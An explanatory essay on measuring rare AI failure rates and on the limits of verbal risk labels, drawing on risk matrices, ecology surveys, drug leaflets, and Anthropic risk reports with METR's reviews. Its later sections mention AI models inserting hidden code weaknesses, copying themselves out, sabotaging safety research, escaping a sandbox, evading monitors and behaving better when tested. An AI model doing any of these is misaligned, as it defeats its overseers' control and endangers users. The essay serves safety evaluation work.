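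A single fixed answer is an imperfect stand-in for harmful help, because a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched the answers for a keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which a prompt in the larger group had a failure chance above 50% but no prompt in the small test did.

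### Checks against direct counts

All of these estimates rest on assumptions, and nobody can run enough ordinary trials to check each estimate. But researchers can test a method on events just common enough to count, or on events whose probability they can calculate another way. The studies differ greatly in how much of this testing they include.

| Study | Rate estimated for | Access needed | Check |
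|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | many random prompts | internals | about 4.3 billion direct samples, for rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |
| Jones and colleagues | many prompts | token probabilities or repeated answers | direct measurements on up to 90,000 prompts |
| Dorman and colleagues | one fixed prompt | answers only | 4.2 million direct samples, which do not reach the far tail |
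| Parulekar and Liu | many random prompts | internals | the same reference rates as Wu and Hilton |
| Yang and colleagues | one fixed prompt | weights | mostly calculated reference rates, down to 1 in a billion |
| Eshra and colleagues | many artificial prompts | answers only | direct samples for four combinations of model, prompts and behaviour |

The 4.3 billion direct samples provide the strongest check by counting, but even they contain few of the rarest events. An event with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would occur about 43,000 times, while one with a rate of 1 in a billion would occur about four times. Parulekar and Liu put the standard error of the reference rate at 48% in the second case, so part of an estimate's apparent error may come from the reference rate.

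Yang and colleagues avoided this problem for their token events. At every step of an ordinary answer, the original model assigns a probability to the target token, even when it outputs another. They added up these probabilities until the token first appeared, then averaged the totals over many answers. This gives the event's rate without waiting for the event to happen. For the rarest events, the standard error of these reference rates was around 1%. The check is convincing for those events, but the calculation depends on a simple definition of the event, and no similar shortcut exists for deciding whether a long answer was manipulative.

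Eshra and colleagues ran their method five times on each of the four combinations they checked, and each combination's average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates these comparisons cover. Their lowest estimated failure rate for a commercial model was about 1 in 4,300. The failures that would justify such a method at a billion requests a day are far rarer.

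Checks also depend on how researchers score an error. Suppose the true rate is one in a million. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 is too high by a factor of 100, and an estimate of zero misses the failure completely. Yet if the score is the square of the relative error, the first estimate gets a penalty of 9,801 and the second a penalty of only 1. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which punishes underestimates more heavily:

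loss = r − ln r − 1, where r = true rate ÷ estimated rate

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, using the true rates to choose the adjustment. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know the true rates in practice. Their own score adds a small constant that keeps the loss finite, and a setting that controls how much more an underestimate is penalized than an overestimate.

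Which method looks best can depend on how errors are weighted. When Parulekar and Liu treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations in two of the three models and tied in the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, recombining did better because it tended to overestimate the rarest events. A developer who most fears missing a failure might reasonably prefer recombining, even though it was less accurate overall. Parulekar and Liu also state that their results do not certify a model as safe, since the estimates could be wrong if the fitted distribution is wrong.

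Even when counts confirm that a method works at one level of rarity, the same pattern may not continue for rarer failures. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six. A new kind of failure that appears only once in 10 million prompts would not show up among the ten riskiest of 1,000. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that importance-sampling weights can look stable because the sample contains none of the failures that the modified copy seldom produces.

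Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in use, and more trials of the same kind cannot test this assumption. They did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour. Developers could take prompts from real conversations, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, and extrapolate to rarer failures. They could also update the forecast after release, as Jones and colleagues suggest, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among actual requests.

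## Can a frequency rating support a safety decision?

A frequency rating can support only some safety decisions. A developer who wants to close a security hole needs to know only that a model has used it, but a hospital that wants to keep expected harm below a limit needs a failure rate and an estimate of how bad each failure is.

| Decision | With an unanchored "rare" | With "rare" anchored at under 0.1% |
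|---|---|---|
| Whether a failure exists | Enough, once somebody has confirmed a case | Enough, once somebody has confirmed a case |
| Which of two failures to fix first | Enough if one is both more frequent and more severe | Often enough if the classes are far apart |
| Whether a rate has changed | Large changes only, with many ratings and consistent raters | The same, with a rough idea of the size |
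| Whether expected harm is below a limit | Not enough | Enough if the whole possible range is on one side of the limit |

One confirmed case proves that a failure exists. If a red-team review finds that a model can read files outside its sandbox, the developer can repair the sandbox without knowing whether this happens in one run in a hundred or one in a million. Somebody has to check the case, because an automated grader's flag may be a false alarm. No rating can prove that a failure does not exist, which is much harder than proving that it does.

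### Which failure to fix first

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood category with a severity category. Each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red. The method is quick, but it can rank a lower-risk failure above a higher-risk one.

Suppose a team defines "rare" as below 0.1% of uses, "occasional" as 0.1% to 1%, and "severe" as 10 to 100 units of harm per failure. The units could be hours of lost work or thousands of pounds.

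| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| Frequency class | rare | occasional |
| Harm per failure | 90 units | 11 units |
| Severity class | severe | severe |
| Expected harm per 100,000 uses | 8,100 units | 1,210 units |

Failures A and B are both classed as severe, and B ranks higher because its frequency is rated "occasional". But A causes nearly seven times as much expected harm. Their rates are almost the same but fall on either side of a category boundary, while the large difference in harm doesn't affect the ranking because both failures are in the same severity class.

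The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that this problem is general. A typical matrix, he found, may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices do worst when more frequent hazards are less severe. In one of Cox's examples, frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a class boundary at 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated "medium" because its frequency is high, although its expected harm is only 0.035. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated "low", but its expected harm is 0.14. Every "low" hazard in this example has a higher expected harm than every "medium" one, so a manager would do better to reverse the ratings.

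A released model's failures may well follow this pattern, because developers try hardest to fix failures that are both common and severe. Those that remain will tend to be either common and mild or rare and severe.

Cox also proposed, as a minimum standard for matrices, that every hazard in the top priority category should have greater expected harm than every hazard in the bottom one. If the frequency scale starts at zero, the lowest class includes hazards so infrequent that their expected harm is close to zero. Under this standard, a failure rated "rare" therefore can't have top priority, even if it would be catastrophic. A team that worries mainly about such failures would have to divide "rare" into narrower classes or estimate the rates directly.

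One later attempt to repair the method, *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012), recommends logarithmic scales. If each class on both axes spans a factor of ten, a team can number the classes upwards from the lowest and score a failure by adding its two class numbers. When two scores differ by one, the lower-scoring failure may still be worse, but by less than a factor of ten. This happens in about one in 24 such pairs if failures are spread evenly across each class on a logarithmic scale. It cannot happen when the scores differ by two or more. These guarantees do not cover open-ended classes such as "under 1 in 10 million".

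Better scales do not make people agree on the ratings. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that different people gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that the differences remained large after lengthy reflection. Duijm's *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015) suggests plotting hazards on continuous scales of probability and consequence instead. On such a plot, failures A and B would be almost level on the frequency axis and far apart on the severity axis, so people would be unlikely to rank B first.

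Even a correct ranking by expected harm may not be the best order for repairs, because it ignores how long each repair takes. If A takes six months to fix and B takes an hour, the team should probably fix B first.

### Whether a rate has changed

Ecologists have calculated how many ratings they need to detect a change. In *Recommendations for Intertidal Biodiversity Surveillance*, Burrows, Moore and Hawkins (2009) used ratings of 57 seashore species from 617 sites around Britain and Ireland. For each species, they worked out the share of sites in each ACFOR category. They then shifted those shares until the average rating had risen or fallen by one or two categories, and drew 1,000 random samples of sites from the shifted distribution. They used a chi-squared test to compare each sample with the original shares. The power of a survey is the proportion of samples in which the test detects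 the change at the 5% significance level.

| Change in average rating | Sites needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Down two categories | 50 |
| Down one category | 85 |
| Up one category | 39 |
| Up two categories | fewer than 20 |

These figures are averages over the 57 species, and surveys of some species need many more sites. For example, a survey would need 75 sites, almost twice the average, to detect a rise of one category in the limpet *Patella ulyssiponensis*.

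In the summary, Burrows and colleagues say the 50 sites are enough to detect a decrease of "an order of magnitude", or tenfold. The definitions in the main text do not support this. They define a fall of one category as a decline to 20% of the former abundance, and a fall of two as a decline to 4%, a 25-fold decrease. If each category is a fivefold step, a tenfold decrease is about 1.4 categories, so detecting it would probably take between 50 and 85 sites.

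Even the fivefold step is only a rough average. In Hiscock's SACFOR table, two categories correspond to a hundredfold change in density but only about a fourfold change in cover. The simulation shifted categories and did not use densities or percentages, so it is safest to say that 50 sites are enough to detect an average fall of two categories.

A fall of that size can already be a disaster by the time a survey detects it. Burrows and colleagues give the example of egg wrack, a large brown seaweed. If it fell from "abundant" to "frequent", its cover would drop from over 30% of the rock to under 5%, and the habitat it forms would effectively be lost. Smaller changes take much larger surveys to detect. A survey would need more than 200 sites to detect the changes that climate models forecast for the 2020s, even in the most temperature-sensitive species.

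Decreases in scarce species are especially hard to detect. If a species lives at 5% of sites, a random sample of 50 sites has about an 8% chance of missing it. Surveyors who failed to find it could not conclude at the 5% significance level that anything had changed, even if the species had died out. A developer who tests 50 kinds of task has the same difficulty showing that they have eliminated a failure that used to affect 5% of kinds.

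The advice about single sites applies to AI testing, but the site numbers do not transfer directly because they depend on how much seashores differ from each other. In *Marine Strategy Framework Directive Indicators for UK Rocky Shores Part 1*, Burrows, Mieszkowska and Hawkins (2014) warn that habitat differences and surveyor errors make the results from any one shore noisy, and they recommend comparing groups of sites between periods or areas. Likewise, a change from "occasional" to "rare" for one failure on one kind of task is weak evidence of improvement. The evidence is much stronger if ratings fall on most of 80 kinds of task and the same reviewers rated both models.

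Testers can use counts to detect a change in the failure rate on a single kind of task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, they need about 11,000 independent trials of each model. They would expect 11 failures from the old model and about one from the new one. For a fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, they would need about 1.1 million trials of each.

### Whether expected harm is below a limit

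Expected harm is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate and by the average harm per failure. A reader can use a frequency rating in this calculation only if the rating is tied to a range of failure rates, not just a word such as "rare". The reader can then calculate a range for expected harm and check whether all of it is on one side of the limit.

Suppose people use a model 100,000 times a day, and the developer will accept no more than 500 units of harm a day from any one kind of failure. The table shows the possible harm per day for each combination of classes.

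| | Mild: under 1 unit | Moderate: 1 to 10 units | Severe: 10 to 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare: under 0.1% | under 100 | under 1,000 | under 10,000 |
| Occasional: 0.1% to 1% | under 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 |

The ratings are enough to decide only two of the six cases. A failure that is rare and mild is acceptable, and one that is occasional and severe is not. In the other four cases the range includes the limit, so the developer needs a better estimate of the rate, the harm or both.

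For a severe failure, 500 units a day could mean as few as five failures, or one in 20,000 uses. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 60,000 trials on representative requests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 20,000.

A limit on total harm is even harder to check, because ratings cannot be added together. Ten kinds of failure could each be rare and mild, causing just under 100 units of harm a day, and together cause nearly 1,000. A reviewer who saw ten green cells in a risk matrix could easily miss that total.

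### Words and numbers in drug leaflets

Patients use frequency words tied to numeric ranges when they decide whether to take a medicine. In the European Union, these ranges are the EMA's tenfold bands, in which "common" means 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 and "rare" means 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

The bands help only if readers know them. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) gave patients who took statins either a word or a percentage for the risk of a side effect. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put its probability at 34% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who saw a percentage. For pancreatitis, the averages were 18% with "rare" and 2.1% with a percentage. The official upper limit for "rare" is 0.1%, so the average estimate from patients who saw only the word was at least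 180 times too high. Patients who saw a percentage also overestimated the risk, but by far less.

Adding the word to the number can bring back some of the bias. *Combined verbal and numerical expressions increase perceived risk of medicine side-effects* (Knapp, Gardner and Woolf, 2016), a randomised trial, found that readers thought the risks were higher when they saw both words and numbers than when they saw numbers alone.

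Where the number appears also matters. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how readers interpreted sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines phrases such as "very likely" in a table. Readers' interpretations often differed from the official definitions, even when they could consult the table. They were closer when the sentence itself included the numerical range. If a system card defined "rare" only on page 3, readers would probably misinterpret the word on page 150 too.

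Patients overestimate a drug's risk when they read "rare", and may refuse a useful medicine as a result. An engineer who reads "rare" in a system card might make the opposite mistake and treat the failure as negligible. These experiments do not show which error is more likely, but giving a rate beside the word would make both less likely.

### Overall labels such as "very low"

Developers also describe a model's total risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk that Anthropic's models would act autonomously in ways that contributed to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* described the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes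 settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

From the words "higher than for previous models", a reader can learn that the risk rose, which may be reason enough to improve the safeguards, but not whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold. The April summary also gives no probability for "very low". Anthropic is more specific about severity. As an example of the very large effects it is concerned about, it mentions a proportional increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, which would turn a 2% chance into at least 3%.

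Anthropic based the April label on its judgements of whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether an attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. It then considered six routes to serious harm, such as inserting hidden weaknesses into code or copying itself out of the company. For each route, it listed the factors that reduce the risk and rated how much each one contributes. Of the 21 ratings, 11 are "moderate" and 10 are "weak".

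Readers cannot calculate a "very low" risk from these ratings. Three factors, each rated moderate, protect against hidden weaknesses in code. Acting independently, they would together cut the risk a thousandfold if each cut it tenfold, but only eightfold if each halved it.

The factors may also be correlated. Anthropic's arguments that tests would have revealed bad goals and that monitors would catch bad actions both rely on the model's limited ability to hide its intentions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model would attempt something harmful and a 10% chance that an attempt would succeed. The combined risk is 1% if these are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if both happen only when Anthropic has underestimated the model's ability to hide its intentions.

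The argument in the August report has a similar structure. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they are independent.

### METR's reviews of the labels

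An outside reviewer can accept a rating and still disagree with the reasons for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the August rating. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as rated, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

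How long a low risk rating stays valid depends on why the risk is low. The rating may still apply to a somewhat more capable model if good safeguards keep the risk low, but it could be out of date at the next release if the risk is low because the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with "low" would not know to check again.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report therefore had less reason to doubt the rating than METR did.

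METR (2026) had raised a related concern in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A "very low" rating based on clean test results is only as reliable as the tests are at revealing bad behaviour.

A risk rating can stay the same while confidence in it falls. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated research, the danger that AI speeds up AI development itself, at "low" but was noticeably less sure of it because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible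 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone deciding whether to take the precautions tied to that threshold needs to know whether the models have crossed it, which a "low" rating does not show.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that readers can form their own views. The evidence would also help readers judge the evaluators, because without it a verdict from METR would be as hard to check as one from Anthropic.

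People who agree on a label may still mean different things by it. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his team wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he later asked the members what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

### When a word misleads less than a number

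A verbal rating is legitimate when no valid rate exists. For example, Anthropic has no set of past cases from which to count how often a model secretly sabotages safety research, and a rate from ordinary use might not apply once staff start using the model in a new way. An expert can still reason about how such sabotage would work and how likely someone would be to notice it.

For two of its six routes to harm, Anthropic considers how often a model would have to act. In the first, a model does slightly poor work across many safety projects. It would have to do this very often to cause serious harm, and researchers who pay close attention to the quality of its work would probably notice. In the second, a model tampers with a few important experiments, so even a small number of actions could be enough. A "rare" tendency to sabotage work would therefore matter little on the first route but a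 great deal on the second. Even a precise count of sabotage across all projects would not reveal this difference.

A precise number can also attract more trust than it deserves. Anthropic's ceiling for dishonesty by Mythos Preview, 0.0002% of completions, does not measure the chance that the model will cause a disaster, but someone might quote it that way because it is the most exact figure in the argument. The rating "very low" is vaguer, but it at least describes the chance of a disaster. Similarly, the 82% rate of severe harm in Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity exercise would mislead a bank more than a plain warning that the model may break rules when a task has no permitted solution.

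This defence applies to judgement in general, and experts can also express their judgement as a range of probabilities, with reasons. For example, an expert might put the chance of successful sabotage in the next six months at between 0.1% and 3%, mainly because monitors have missed disguised actions in tests. The range shows how unsure the expert is, and two experts who would both have written "very low" can find out whether they agree. If the safety limit is 1%, the experts and the decision-maker can also see that the evidence does not yet settle whether the risk is below it.
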